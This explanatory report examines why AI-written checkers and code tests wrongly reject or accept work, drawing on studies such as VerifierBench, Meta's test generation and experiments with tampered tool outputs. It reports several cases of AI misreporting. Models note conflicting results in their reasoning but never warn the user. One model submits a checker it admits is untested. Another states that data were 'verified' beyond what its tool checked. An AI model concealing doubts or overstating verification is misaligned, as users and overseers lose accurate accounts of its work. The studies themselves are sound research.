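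**Conventions.** A checker can reject a correct result because the two follow different conventions. Gao's chain of five maps lists the outputs in the reverse of Alpöge's order, so its determinant is 2 instead of −2. A checker that uses one order but compares the determinant with the value for the other will report FAIL. The conjecture requires only a nonzero constant, so the sign doesn't matter, but the assistant may not realise this if its program only compares two numbers.

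Some versions of the conjecture require the determinant to be exactly 1. An assistant testing for that value would find −2 and reject the counterexample. Dividing the map's first output by −2 fixes this, because it makes the determinant 1 and the three points still have a common image.

Some tasks, such as those an AI agent carries out for a customer, have no mathematical statement. Specification errors for these tasks are often unjustified checks.

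### What formal proof tools catch

Proof assistants such as Lean and Isabelle seem like a natural way to avoid these bugs. The user or the assistant writes the statement in a formal language, and the software checks every step of the proof against fixed logical rules. There is no rounding, and an incomplete proof doesn't count. Apart from rare bugs in the software, a proof that passes proves the formal statement.

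In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) used Isabelle to verify that the Jacobian determinant of Alpöge's map is −2 everywhere, that the three points have the same image, and that the map has no polynomial inverse. They also proved that the nine entries in their formal matrix are the partial derivatives of the map. Without this step, Isabelle could have certified the determinant of some other matrix that they had named "Jacobian".

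Their work therefore helps connect the formal statement to the ordinary one, but no software can fully establish that the two match. *Theory Jacobian_Counterexample*, the file with the formal proof, separately defines a counterexample, a "strong" counterexample and a "normalized" one. Isabelle can prove how these definitions are related, but a person has to read them and decide whether they express what Keller meant.

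If an assistant translates a user's correct claim into the wrong formal statement, proof-checking software can certify a counterexample to that statement and make the claim look false. For example, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), since the true answer isn't a natural number. Suppose a user claims that (a − b) + b always equals a, which is true of the integers. If the assistant declares a and b as natural numbers, Lean will accept a = 2 and b = 3 as a counterexample, because the left side is then 0 + 3 = 3. The proof is valid for Lean's natural-number subtraction, but it doesn't refute the user's claim about integers.

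Researchers have even produced false statements of this kind on purpose. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Disprove*, wanted to train language models to find counterexamples and needed a large supply of statements that might be false. They took theorems that people or models had already proved in Lean, each of the form

$$\forall x: \; H_1(x) \rightarrow H_2(x) \rightarrow C(x),$$

which means that the conclusion C holds for every x that satisfies the conditions H₁ and H₂. They then removed one condition, say H₁. If the theorem needed it, the remaining statement is false, and a counterexample is any x that satisfies H₂ but not C. From 43,990 theorems in Lean's main library they made 88,217 such problems, and from all their sources about 575,000.

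An assistant does the same thing by accident when it forgets a condition. The trained model's success rate at the first attempt was 47% to 74% higher than that of the strongest comparison model, and Lean verified the counterexamples. As models get better at finding counterexamples, they will also get better at producing formal proofs that refute statements their users never made.

If the assistant drops condition H₁ from a true theorem, every counterexample it finds must violate H₁, because any x that satisfies both H₁ and H₂ also satisfies C. Alpöge's map violates the degree limit in Wang's theorem, x + x³ doesn't have a constant slope, and n = 40 lies outside Euler's range. A user who suspects a false refutation can therefore check the counterexample against each condition in the original claim, without reading any code.

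The user needs the right counterexample, and a formal proof doesn't guarantee that they get it. Li and colleagues point out that when Lean accepts a proof that a counterexample exists, the proof may use a different one from the one the model proposed. The assistant might then show the user a counterexample that nobody has verified, alongside a valid proof that uses another.

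## How often do model-written checkers reject correct work?

Model-written checkers often rejected correct work in the largest study so far, the VerifierBench benchmark, in which Yin and colleagues had 19 models write checkers for the work of AI agents. Depending on the model, the checkers passed 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions (the *acceptance rate*) and failed 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones (the *rejection rate*).

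### The VerifierBench results

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks for AI agents. In 95 of them, an agent has to call the right functions with the right arguments, for example to cancel five restaurant bookings. In another 80, it has to leave a simulated shop, bank or other service in the right state. In the remaining 47, it has to write a patch that fixes a bug in real software.

For each task, a model received the same instruction and environment as an agent would, and wrote one program that had to return PASS or FAIL for any solution. It could test its draft on solutions of its own. The researchers then ran the finished checkers on 4,993 solutions that the models had never seen. Of these, 1,566 were valid: one reference solution per task, 840 variants that differed only in details such as formatting, and 504 that used a different implementation or approach. The other 3,427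 contained ordinary mistakes or attempts to trick the checker.

All 19 models used the same *harness*, the software that lets a model run commands and shows it the results. Each table cell gives the acceptance rate, then the rejection rate, in percent.

| | Function calls (95 tasks) | Final state (80 tasks) | Software patches (47 tasks) | All 222 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 92.8 / 90.2 | 31.0 / 98.1 | 78.3 / 97.5 | 67.4 / 94.6 |
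| **Claude Opus 4.8** | 92.1 / 75.9 | 41.2 / 93.3 | 63.4 / 95.6 | 67.7 / 86.3 |
| **Average of 19 models** | 79.2 / 85.8 | 27.7 / 85.2 | 40.2 / 90.6 | 52.4 / 86.6 |

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8 had the best combined scores, but even their results varied widely by type of task. On function-call tasks, where a checker mostly compares names and arguments, checkers from eight of the 19 models accepted valid work more reliably than they rejected invalid work. On final-state tasks, no model's checkers accepted even half of the valid solutions.

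A valid solution may also not get a PASS because the checker crashes or runs out of time, which isn't a refutation. This was rare for most models. Astra's checkers rejected 545 of the 1,566 valid solutions (35%) and gave no decision on nine. Opus's rejected 480 (31%) and gave no decision on 33. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rejected only 325 (21%) but gave no decision on 244, so they produced fewer false refutations than Astra's even though their overall acceptance rate was slightly lower.

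Astra's checkers rejected 43% of the alternative solutions and 30% of the reference solutions, so doing a task in the expected way only somewhat reduced the risk of rejection.

### Checkers that reject everything

Most of the false rejections came from checkers that returned FAIL for every solution to their task, right or wrong. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine of the models, these *all-reject checkers* produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections.

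The researchers also had Astra write a separate set of checkers for the same 222 tasks, using little reasoning. Of these, 123 accepted every valid solution, 76 accepted none, and 23 accepted some. The overall acceptance rate for valid solutions was 64.0%, but the chance of rejection varied widely between checkers, because about a third were useless and most of the others worked well.

All-reject checkers also make the rejection rates look better than they should. A program that does nothing except print "FAIL" would reject 100% of invalid solutions. In the extra set of Astra checkers, 75 rejected everything. Without them, the remaining 147 accepted about 97% of valid solutions and rejected about 92% of invalid ones, so the usual imbalance between the two rates disappears. (This calculation flatters the acceptance rate, since it removes checkers precisely because they accepted nothing.)

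A high rejection rate can be misleading. On the final-state tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol's checkers rejected every attempt to trick them, but they accepted only 23.0% of the valid solutions.

In a conversation, an assistant normally runs its checker on one claim. If the checker would reject anything, its FAIL looks exactly like the FAIL from a sound checker that has found a real mistake.

A checker can reject every solution because it depends on something its author never obtained. In one task, an agent had to exchange a pair of earbuds for a customer. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a checker that compared the state of the shop after the exchange with a target state. The checker was supposed to produce the target state by replaying an exchange that Opus had written out, but Opus had never successfully run that exchange, and the checker had no usable target state. It rejected all nine valid solutions and all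 eight invalid ones.

The same model did better in a different harness, Anthropic's Claude Code. It carried out the exchange in the simulated shop, saved the resulting state, and built that state into the checker, which then judged all 17 solutions correctly. Across all tasks, Opus's acceptance rate rose from 67.7% to 75.8% with Claude Code, and its rejection rate rose from 86.3% to 90.4%. This was the best combined score of the 36 pairings of model and harness.

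A company's own harness doesn't always help its model. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance rate fell from 56.8% to 32.3% when it used OpenAI's Codex. The harnesses also had different reasoning settings, so these comparisons can't show which feature made the difference. More reasoning made little difference to Astra's combined score (the sum of the two rates, minus 100), which was 0.5 points higher with high effort than with low effort in one harness and 1.3 points lower in the other.

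### Why the models' own tests missed the bugs

Many broken checkers got through even though the models could test them before submitting them. To find out why, Yin and colleagues read the code and logs of selected Astra checkers. They traced the false rejections of 16 checkers to unjustified checks. In eight cases, the model's tests had succeeded but couldn't have revealed the problem. In the other eight, the model had never seen its checker accept a complete solution.

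One task asked for a fix to a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Astra's checker tried to stop patches from interfering with the tests by rejecting any patch that changed a file with one of a few names, including `__init__.py`. Python projects use this name for many ordinary files, and all four valid patches in the test set changed one of them, so the checker rejected all four without running them.

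Astra had tested the checker with its own correct patch, but that patch changed `query.py`, and none of the tests triggered the ban on `__init__.py`. The first tests failed for unrelated reasons, such as a badly formatted patch, and Astra fixed these problems until the correct patch passed and an incorrect one failed.

Yin and colleagues call this *confirmatory self-testing*. Testing more correct patches to `query.py` would not have exposed the bug. Neither would testing more incorrect ones, because a checker that rejects them for the wrong reason still gives the right result. Astra needed to try a correct patch that changed a different file. It wrote another checker for the same task in Claude Code, this time protecting the test files and running the patched software. That version accepted all four valid patches and rejected all ten invalid ones, so the ban had not been needed to catch the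 invalid patches.

The test for the bank task mentioned earlier is one of those that never succeed. Astra had written its list of permitted operations to reject solutions that made unrelated changes to the bank's records, but it left out the harmless look-up of past disputes.

Astra then wrote a solution that it expected to pass. This solution didn't include the look-up, so even a successful test would have missed the bug. The test returned FAIL because Astra had used up its allowed runs of the simulated bank. Astra acknowledged in its final message that it had not finished checking whether correct solutions pass, but submitted the checker anyway. Another Astra checker, for a different bank task, left out the same look-up and also rejected every valid solution.

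A checker for a retail task failed in a similar way. It had to recognise an order containing three office items: a keyboard, an office chair and a pair of headphones. Astra identified office items with a keyword list that included "headset" but not "headphones", so the checker counted two items instead of three and rejected all nine valid solutions.

The limit on runs may have contributed to these failures. Each model could run the simulated environment 20 times per task, which had to cover both exploring the task and testing the checker. At high reasoning effort, Astra tried to exceed the limit on 77 of the 127 final-state and software tasks in one harness and on 98 in the other. In one harness, it did so on 30 of the 32 shop and bank tasks before it had written any version of the checker. An assistant in a conversation may have no such limit, but it can still spend most of its effort writing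 the checker and too little testing it.

### How far do these rates apply to a user's claim?

VerifierBench contains tasks for AI agents, not mathematical claims, so the rate at which its checkers reject correct work could be too high or too low for a user's new result. It could be too high because the models had to write their checkers without seeing the solutions, and some checkers failed only because valid work arrived in a format the model hadn't expected. An assistant that tests a formula can see the formula and write the program to suit it, which should prevent some of these errors. The rate could be too low because the models could usually explore an environment where they could see what a correct outcome looks like, and an assistant that tests a new theorem often has nothing comparable.

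The study also has limits. Each model wrote one checker per task in each harness, and the researchers did not repeat the main experiment or test the differences for statistical significance, so models with similar scores could easily change places in another run. Yin and colleagues chose the 16 checkers above because they helped to explain known failures, and most of the logs the researchers read came from Astra. These cases therefore show how false rejections happen, but not how common each cause is. The results also depend on the answers of the original benchmarks' checkers, which the researchers audited before using them.

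### False alarms at Meta

Meta has used model-written tests on software that more than 3.5 billion people rely on. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that examines risky code changes. It writes tests that the old version of the code passes and looks for any that the new version fails. Such a failure may reveal a mistake, but it may also reflect the change the engineer wanted to make.

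Of the 22,126 generated tests the researchers studied, 231 (about 1%) passed on the old version and failed on the new one. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the researchers contacted 41 engineers about failures that looked serious. Eight were real faults, and four of these would have caused severe problems. So about four in five of the serious-looking failures did not lead to a confirmed fault.

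Dividing the eight faults by the 22,126 tests would not give a valid fault rate. More than half of the tests came from an older system that tried to write tests the code would pass, and the researchers ran some of the other comparisons only in November, after they had contacted the engineers.

Becker and colleagues also reviewed 600 failures by hand to find common causes of false alarms. In some cases, the software that runs the tests had crashed. In others, the model had written a faulty stand-in for another part of the system, or the test required the code to list its data in a particular order when any order would do. A checker that tests a formula can have much the same bugs. The researchers then asked language models to identify false alarms, which they did with over 98% precision. However, the researchers warn that almost all the failures were false alarms, so a program that labeled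 every failure a false alarm would also have scored highly.

False alarms took little of the engineers' time because of how the researchers reported them. The researchers described how the code's behaviour had changed and asked whether this was intended, without telling engineers that their code was wrong or asking them to study the test. For example, they might point out that a condition that used to be true was now false, and ask "is that expected?" An engineer who had just written the change could usually answer within minutes. Only those who found the new behaviour surprising had to look at the test.

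Meta's figure of 8 out of 41 is the share of alarms that were correct, which is different from VerifierBench's acceptance rate. The 56% and 30% that researchers found for tests of Python packages and other large programs are also shares of correct alarms. These shares depend on how much of the work was faulty. If nearly all the code is correct, even a good checker will produce mostly false alarms, because there are few real faults to find.

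### Rejecting correct programs without running them

Models also reject correct work when they don't write a checker. In *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, Jin and Chen (2025) gave three models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct Python solution, and asked them to decide by reading alone whether the program met its description.

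On HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks, the models first had to answer only yes or no. GPT-4o recognised 52.4% of the correct programs as correct, Gemini 2.0 Flash 59.1% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 78.0%. When Jin and Chen also asked the models to explain their answers and correct any program they rejected, GPT-4o's figure fell to 11.0%, Gemini's to 53.0% and Claude's to 67.0%.

Jin and Chen suggest that a model that has to supply a correction starts to assume that something needs correcting. This may be part of the reason, but most of GPT-4o's decline on HumanEval came from the request for an explanation alone, which lowered its score to 22.0%. The effect also varied across models and tasks. On a second set of tasks, Gemini scored 72.5% with both the shortest and the longest prompt. On a third, Claude's score rose from 56.9% to 66.1% when it had to explain its judgment, then fell to 55.3%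 when it also had to offer a correction.

Other instructions helped. In one version, the model described what the program should do, described what it actually did, and then compared the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o recognised 85.4% of the HumanEval programs as correct. All the programs in the experiment were correct, so a model could have scored 100% by always answering yes. The new prompt may have made GPT-4o more accurate or only more lenient.

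*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) also included incorrect programs. GPT-4-turbo, the best of the eight models tested, judged half of these to be correct, so models of that generation often accepted incorrect code too. All the models in both studies are now out of date, and current ones may have different error rates.

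### Tests that reject their own example

Tests that the model under study didn't write can also reject correct work. As described earlier, developers flagged most of the tasks in SWE-bench for tests that might do so. Crupi and colleagues found a clearer example in CoderEval, the set of 460 programming problems they used. Each problem comes with tests and an example of a correct solution, and in 59 problems (13%) the example failed the tests.

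Such a failure can have causes such as a mistake in the tests or missing software on the computer that runs them. Whatever the cause, anyone who relied on those tests would have rejected the benchmark's own solution. Crupi and colleagues also found the opposite fault in 27 other problems, where the tests passed a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value.

Two simple checks revealed these faults. Running the example solution showed which tests rejected correct work, and running a function that did nothing showed which tests accepted almost anything. This was possible because CoderEval supplies a solution that its creators believe to be correct.

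### Evidence in the other direction

Checkers can also be too lenient, especially when a model tests its own work. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had models write programs for finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend and move. The models could run and test their code before submitting it. The researchers then studied 249 wrong submissions.

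All 249 had been tested in some way. In 73.1% of cases, the model had tried too narrow a range of conditions, and in 70.3%, including some of the same cases, it had relied on general properties that a wrong program can also have. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the movement it was trying to calculate, so a program that always answered "zero" would have passed.

In 28.5% of cases, the program and the test contained the same mistake. In one task, Kimi K3 misunderstood a property of the material and used that misunderstanding in both its program and the test's expected answers, so the test passed. But the program failed four of the researchers' five checks.

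A misreading that leads a model to approve its own code can also lead it to reject a user's correct code. If a user had brought Kimi K3 a correct program for the same task, the program's answers would probably have differed from the ones the test expected, and the test would have failed it. The leniency that Hamdi and colleagues found in self-testing is therefore no reason to expect leniency towards users. Their analysis also covered only wrong submissions, so it couldn't have detected correct work that the tests rejected.

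In a separate part of the study, 15 models wrote tests without being able to run them. A test succeeded only if it accepted a correct program and rejected the faulty ones the researchers had prepared. GPT-6 Astra had the highest success rate, at 82.6%. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best at writing the programs (87.1%), but only 49.9% of its tests succeeded. On one version of a plate-bending problem, it wrote a correct program in all five attempts, but none of its tests succeeded. These results show that a model can solve a problem without being able to write a reliable test for it. Because the success rate combines both conditions, it doesn't show how many tests were too strict and how many were too lenient.

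The most encouraging evidence is in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026), in which a mathematician used AI to check a few dozen published papers in areas that interested him. It reported mistakes in five of them, and he confirmed each one himself. Some of the reports gave counterexamples to the stated theorems. Another identified a flaw in a proof in his own 2023 paper, which his co-author had noticed a few months earlier. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol pointed out the flaw but added that the theorem still seemed to hold.

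This record is much better than the VerifierBench rates would suggest, though it is based on very few papers. If about 30 of them were correct and the AI wrongly rejected none, the true rate of false rejection could still be as high as about 10%. Castillo-Ramirez also says he doesn't know how many mistakes the AI missed. He doesn't mention any test programs, so the AI may have found the mistakes by reading the proofs. Current models may be better at finding a specific error in a written proof than at writing a program that tests a theorem fairly, but these two studies are too different to show whether that is true.

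### No measured rate for new results

Nobody seems to have measured how often an assistant's code wrongly rejects a user's new result. The closest evidence is Max Woolf's informal test with the Jacobian counterexample, but it covered only one claim, and the models probably didn't run any code.

A proper measurement would need correct results that could not have been in the models' training data. Recent theorems with formally verified proofs would be one source, as long as someone had checked that the formal statements matched the ordinary ones. Researchers could ask assistants to test each theorem with a program and count how often the assistants told the user it was false. The test would also need false statements of similar difficulty, because otherwise an assistant that confirmed everything would get a perfect score.

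## Why does a refutation from code seem more authoritative than a confirmation?

If a user claims that something holds for every number, a single exception proves the claim false, while any number of successes leaves it unproven. A failed test can therefore be more informative than a passed one, and this logic justifies part of a FAIL's authority. But it applies only to genuine exceptions, and an untested program can print something that only looks like one.

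### Why one counterexample is enough

In 1934, the philosopher Karl Popper built his account of science on the idea that no list of observations can prove a general law, but one observation can contradict it. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra applied the same idea to software in 1969, remarking that testing can reveal bugs but can't show that there are none.

A long run of passes can be very weak evidence that a claim is true. In 1919, the mathematician George Pólya suggested that if you count from 1 to any larger whole number, at least half of the numbers counted have an odd number of prime factors. (Repeats count, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three.) The first exception comes at 906,150,257. A checker that tried everything up to 900 million would correctly report only passes, even though the conjecture is false.

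Whether a refutation is more conclusive than a confirmation depends on what the user claims. Alpöge claimed that certain points exist, and confirmation is more conclusive for such a claim because one verified example proves it, while a failed search leaves it open. When a computer can settle a claim exactly, as SymPy does for the Jacobian determinant, a PASS and a FAIL from a correct program are equally conclusive.

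### The test can be wrong too

The French physicist Pierre Duhem pointed out in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (1906) that a physicist never tests a hypothesis alone. To predict what an instrument will show, the physicist also has to assume that the instrument works and that the theory behind it is right. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of these assumptions is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

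The same applies to a checker. Let C stand for the user's claim, S for the assumption that the specification matches the claim, K for the assumption that the code implements the specification, and R for the assumption that the run finished and the assistant read its output correctly. Then

$$(C \text{ and } S \text{ and } K \text{ and } R) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{PASS}.$$

If the checker returns FAIL instead, all that follows is

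$$\text{not } C \;\text{ or not } S \;\text{ or not } K \;\text{ or not } R.$$

The assistant can conclude that the claim is false only if it already has good reason to believe the other three.

Physicists sometimes respond well when a measurement contradicts an established theory. In September 2011, the OPERA experiment in Italy reported that neutrinos from CERN, near Geneva, had arrived about 60 billionths of a second earlier than light would have, which would contradict the theory of relativity. The team had already spent months looking for an error, and it asked other physicists to help find one instead of announcing that relativity was wrong. A few months later, it found a loose fibre-optic cable. An assistant's test program, by contrast, is a few minutes old, and often nobody has checked it for errors.

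Duhem thought physicists couldn't decide by logic alone which assumption to give up, and left the choice to their "good sense". Someone with good sense would usually suspect a new, untested program before a result that somebody has worked on for months, but would also consider how surprising the result is.

A PASS also relies on S, K and R. Popper's asymmetry is between a real counterexample and a real success, so it doesn't automatically apply to a program's FAIL and PASS outputs. A user can check whether a reported counterexample is real by working it out without the program. This takes a second in the odd-number example, but few people would work through the 40-digit numbers in the Fermat example by hand.

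### Do people find criticism more convincing?

Most users who believe a failed test probably do so for reasons other than Popper's. Psychology offers several explanations, but the evidence for them is uneven.

Some direct evidence suggests that critics seem clever. The psychologist Teresa Amabile edited New York Times book reviews to be either positive or negative and had participants rate the reviewers, according to *The cruelty incentive* (2023), a blog post about her work. Another blog post, *Do we perceive negative people as smarter and more competent*, reprints the abstract of her 1983 article. According to the abstract, participants rated the negative reviewers as more intelligent, competent and expert, even when independent judges had found the positive review better and more forceful. Participants also liked the negative reviewers less.

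Amabile's article is more than forty years old and reports only two experiments, and it doesn't seem to have a well-known replication. According to its abstract, earlier research using a different method had apparently found the opposite. Her participants were also reading about other people's books, whereas someone who reads a harsh review of their own book has a motive to think badly of the reviewer.

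People also tend to follow a computer's advice without checking it enough, which psychologists call *automation bias*. This is consistent with the quiz experiment described earlier, in which 42% of students gave up a correct answer after talking to an AI assistant. But automation bias alone would make people trust a PASS as much as a FAIL. The experiment with teachers is more relevant, because the AI label made a significant difference only when the score was too harsh.

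Those teachers were marking other people's work, whereas the students in Illinois were judging their own and were better at spotting false refutations than false confirmations. The students' result is evidence against the idea that people simply find a refutation more authoritative. People may examine a refutation more closely and believe it only when they can't find the mistake. Many users won't find the mistake in a forty-line program about an unfamiliar object.

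Users may also trust an assistant's criticism because they expect it to flatter them. If it usually praises everything, a user might discount its praise but assume its criticism is sincere. This is conjecture. In a human parallel, *Poisoned Praise* tested whether powerful people discount compliments more than others do, but praise from a subordinate is quite different from praise from software. Allan Brooks, who believed ChatGPT's praise for three weeks, is a partial counterexample.

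The form of the output may also matter. "FAIL at n=1: 0 != 1" contains a particular case and two numbers, so it reads like a report of a fact. A PASS usually contains no such details, because a program that found no exception has no particular case to print. This explanation is plausible but untested. The quiz experiment suggests that giving reasons makes an assistant more persuasive, but the researchers didn't test the effect of numbers.

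Nobody seems to have run the experiment that would settle most of this question. Researchers would give people a favourable or unfavourable verdict on their own work, and tell only some of them that the assistant had reached it by running a program.

### Models defer to code as well

An assistant has to decide whether to believe its own program before the user sees the verdict. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* by secretly changing the output of code that 14 models ran.

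The researchers used 300 arithmetic problems, with 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. Each model tried every problem three times without code, then solved the problems with a tool that ran its Python programs. Whenever a program ran successfully, the researchers multiplied every number it printed by a hidden factor. In the main condition, the factor made each number 1% to 100% larger, or smaller by the same ratio, and also reversed its sign on half of the problems.

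For example, one problem asked for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5, which is 7.047. A factor of 1.2 would change the result to 8.456. This can't be right, because 2.5⁸ is already about 1,526, more than 637.1. A model could detect the error with this quick check.

The main measure covers only problems that a model had solved in at least two of three attempts without code. On these, the models gave the altered result as their answer 33.5% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 4.7% for Meta's Muse Glimmer to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, which had solved 93.6% of the problems unaided. When the researchers at least doubled the numbers or cut them by more than half, the average fell only to 22.7%.

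The models rejected errors more often when the errors were easy to spot. They accepted 15.5% of altered results with the wrong sign and 50.9% of those with the right sign, and 13.0% of altered results for addition and 57.7% for logarithms. If this pattern extends to other kinds of work, models will defer most to a program when they have no quick way to check it, as is usual with a new theorem.

Running the code again didn't help, because the factor stayed the same for each problem. A *control*, a case with a known answer, would have helped. In the example above, a program that added 1 and 1 would have printed 2.4.

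### The same number from a user

Yang and colleagues also gave six of the models the altered numbers as information from the user, without a tool. The table shows the share of altered content the models accepted on items they could answer correctly on their own.

| Source of the altered content | Presented as a tool result | Presented as user information |
|---|---|---|
| **Code** | 39.4% | 0.2% |
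| **Web search** | 66.7% | 71.1% |
| **Summary by another model** | 26.0% | 25.6% |

The presentation made a large difference only for code. The models almost always rejected a wrong number that came from a user, but accepted the same number about two times in five when it seemed to come from their own program.

Part of this gap may exist because the code condition told the models to use the tool to solve the problem, while the models that got the number from a user had no tool and had to do the arithmetic themselves. The experiment also never made a model choose between a user's number and a program's. Still, it gives users some reason to worry that a model will give less weight to "my calculation gives a different value" than to a line of program output.

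### Doubts that the user never sees

The models often detected that something was wrong. Nearly all of them ran more code when the results were altered, and some mentioned the problem in their reasoning, the text a model produces before its answer. Qwen3-30B, in its thinking mode, gave the altered result in 355 runs. Its reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% of those runs and included the correct value in 73%, but it never warned the user. A larger Qwen model gave the altered result in 173 runs, mentioned a conflict in 96% of them, and warned the user in 12.

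Across all 14 models, only 119 of the 7,520 final answers that repeated an altered result from code (1.6%) contained a warning, and 74 of these came from DeepSeek V4 Flash. Users who read only the final answer would usually have had no idea that the model had any doubts. (The count of conflicts is generous, since it includes remarks about matters such as rounding.)

For three of the models, Yang and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to distinguish correct results from altered ones using the model's internal activity just after the program's output arrived. It succeeded almost perfectly, even though the model had accepted the result in every case. The models' internal activity therefore contained information about the fault that their answers didn't reflect.

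Instructions helped a little. The six models adopted 40.2% of altered code results with no special instructions, and 30.4% when told to check any conflicting result in a substantially different way. With that instruction, they remained almost perfectly accurate when the results were correct. Telling them to inform the user of conflicts reduced adoption only to 38.6%.

This study doesn't directly test false refutations. The models' programs were usually fine, and the researchers introduced the errors by changing the output. A model that reread its code would have found nothing wrong, whereas a model with a buggy checker might find the bug. In ordinary use, Python doesn't multiply its output by 1.2, so trusting it over mental arithmetic is normally sensible. The researchers also changed only numbers, so the word FAIL would have reached the model unchanged.

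The code experiment included none of the most capable current models. Yang and colleagues did test four larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6, on web search. These models replaced 33% to 40% of their correct answers with false information from the altered search results, but this doesn't show how they would treat code.

### Models that overrule the program

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open-source models trained to solve mathematics problems with the help of Python. They used a language model to review more than 32,000 cases. In 40% to 60% of the cases with a wrong final answer, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the program's output. In over half of these conflicts, the solving model followed its own reasoning rather than the output.

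One problem asked for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = ½x² − 9. The program correctly returned 17, but the model had reasoned its way to 18, the value where the curve crosses the x-axis, and gave that as its answer. Xu and colleagues call this kind of mistake "Tool Ignored". It accounted for at least 15% of the errors in every combination of model and problem set they examined.

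The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Yang and colleagues supplied wrong outputs, so a model could err by trusting the program but not by ignoring it. Xu and colleagues examined wrong answers from models whose programs were often right, so they were bound to find many cases in which a model should have trusted its program. The studies also used different models and instructions. Together, the results suggest that models cannot reliably decide when to trust a program, and that both trusting a wrong program and ignoring a right one can be common.

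Xu and colleagues tried to supply one by measuring how confident a model was when it wrote the code. A model writes code in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, …, pₙ are the highest probabilities at each step, the confidence score is their geometric mean:

$$\text{confidence} = (p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n)^{1/n}.$$

A single uncertain token lowers this score considerably. For instance, probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system prompts the model to accept the program's result. Otherwise, it prompts the model to reconsider both its reasoning and its code. Average accuracy across five sets of mathematics problems rose by 4.1 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

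However, a model can be very confident in a wrong program. `range(1, n)` is extremely common in Python, so a model would probably assign it a high probability even in the odd-number loop, where it is a bug. The system might then instruct the model to trust the FAIL.

### Training models not to doubt Python

Developers have a practical reason to discourage models from doubting code results. A model that rechecks Python's arithmetic by hand takes longer, costs more and may introduce mistakes. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) call this habit "code result distrust" and set out to reduce it in *Teaching Language Models to Reason with Tools*.

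The researchers took 30 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and edited a model's solutions by hand. Wherever the model began to recheck a program's output unnecessarily, they inserted a hint such as "We don't need to doubt the accuracy of python calculations". They trained another model on the edited solutions, which then attempted 820 further problems many times. They discarded solutions that had a wrong final answer or still showed distrust of the code, and used the rest for more training.

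After training on only the 30 edited solutions, a model with 32 billion parameters wrote about 30% less text, and its average accuracy on five sets of problems barely changed (from 77.5% to 77.8%). The second stage raised accuracy to 81.3%. These results show no sign that less doubt made the model worse at competition problems.

The hint is right about execution, since Python does what the code tells it to do and a model is unlikely to do whole-number arithmetic more accurately. But correct execution doesn't guarantee an accurate result, as the rounding errors in the Jacobian example show.

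The hint doesn't cover whether the program tests what the user claimed. The researchers say they discouraged only rechecking numerical results and kept the model's habit of checking the logic of its code. That should catch some coding errors, but it may not catch code that tests a different claim from the user's.

This danger is also hard to see in competition problems. Their answers are known, so the researchers could discard most solutions in which a program had solved the wrong problem. If a model has learned from thousands of successful solutions that checking the output is a waste of time, it may also skip the check when a user brings a new theorem, where there is no known answer to reveal that the output is wrong.

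Training a model to be more sceptical isn't easy either. Yang and colleagues trained three models on web-search examples, using several standard methods. The method that most directly rewarded resisting false results reduced the models' acceptance of them by at most 4.7 percentage points, and some of the other methods increased acceptance in some models.

### What models stop checking when they have code

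Access to code changes the kinds of mistakes that models make. In *From Proof to Program*, Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025) compared seven models with and without a Python tool on 1,000 competition problems. They chose problems that code could help with but not fully solve.

The models gave the right final answer 43.3% of the time on average with the tool and 37.8% without it. Among solutions with correct answers, arithmetic errors became less common, but errors of logic and unjustified assumptions became more common for nearly all the models. The tool therefore helped least with the kind of mistake that leads to a specification error.

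Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call the underlying problem *tool-induced myopia*, in which a model concentrates on what the tool can compute and neglects the other reasoning the task needs. For example, it may try many cases and treat the result as a proof, or stop as soon as the code returns something plausible. The researchers noticed that phrases like "systematic checks show" often came just before such shortcuts.

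These experiments show that models may trust either a PASS or a FAIL too much, but none shows that they trust a FAIL more. A model that tests a thousand cases of a universal claim and declares it proven is trusting a PASS too much, which is the mistake Popper and Dijkstra warned about.

*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether AI agents know when not to act, describes a case in which Gemini 3 Flash overstated what a tool had verified. The model called `verify_wellness_evidence`, which doesn't check whether the data make sense spatially, and then reported that the timestamps "have been verified and are in full alignment". It should have declined to present the findings as verified. An assistant makes a similar mistake when it tells the user that a whole theorem is false because its program found a mismatch in one narrow comparison.

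The evidence for tool-induced myopia is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. GPT-5 judged the quality of the reasoning and preferred the solutions written without code in only 52.4% of comparisons on average. For Claude Opus 4, it preferred the solutions written with code. The researchers found the problem in 54.3% of the solutions they read themselves, but they had chosen the ten most suspicious from each model. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier.

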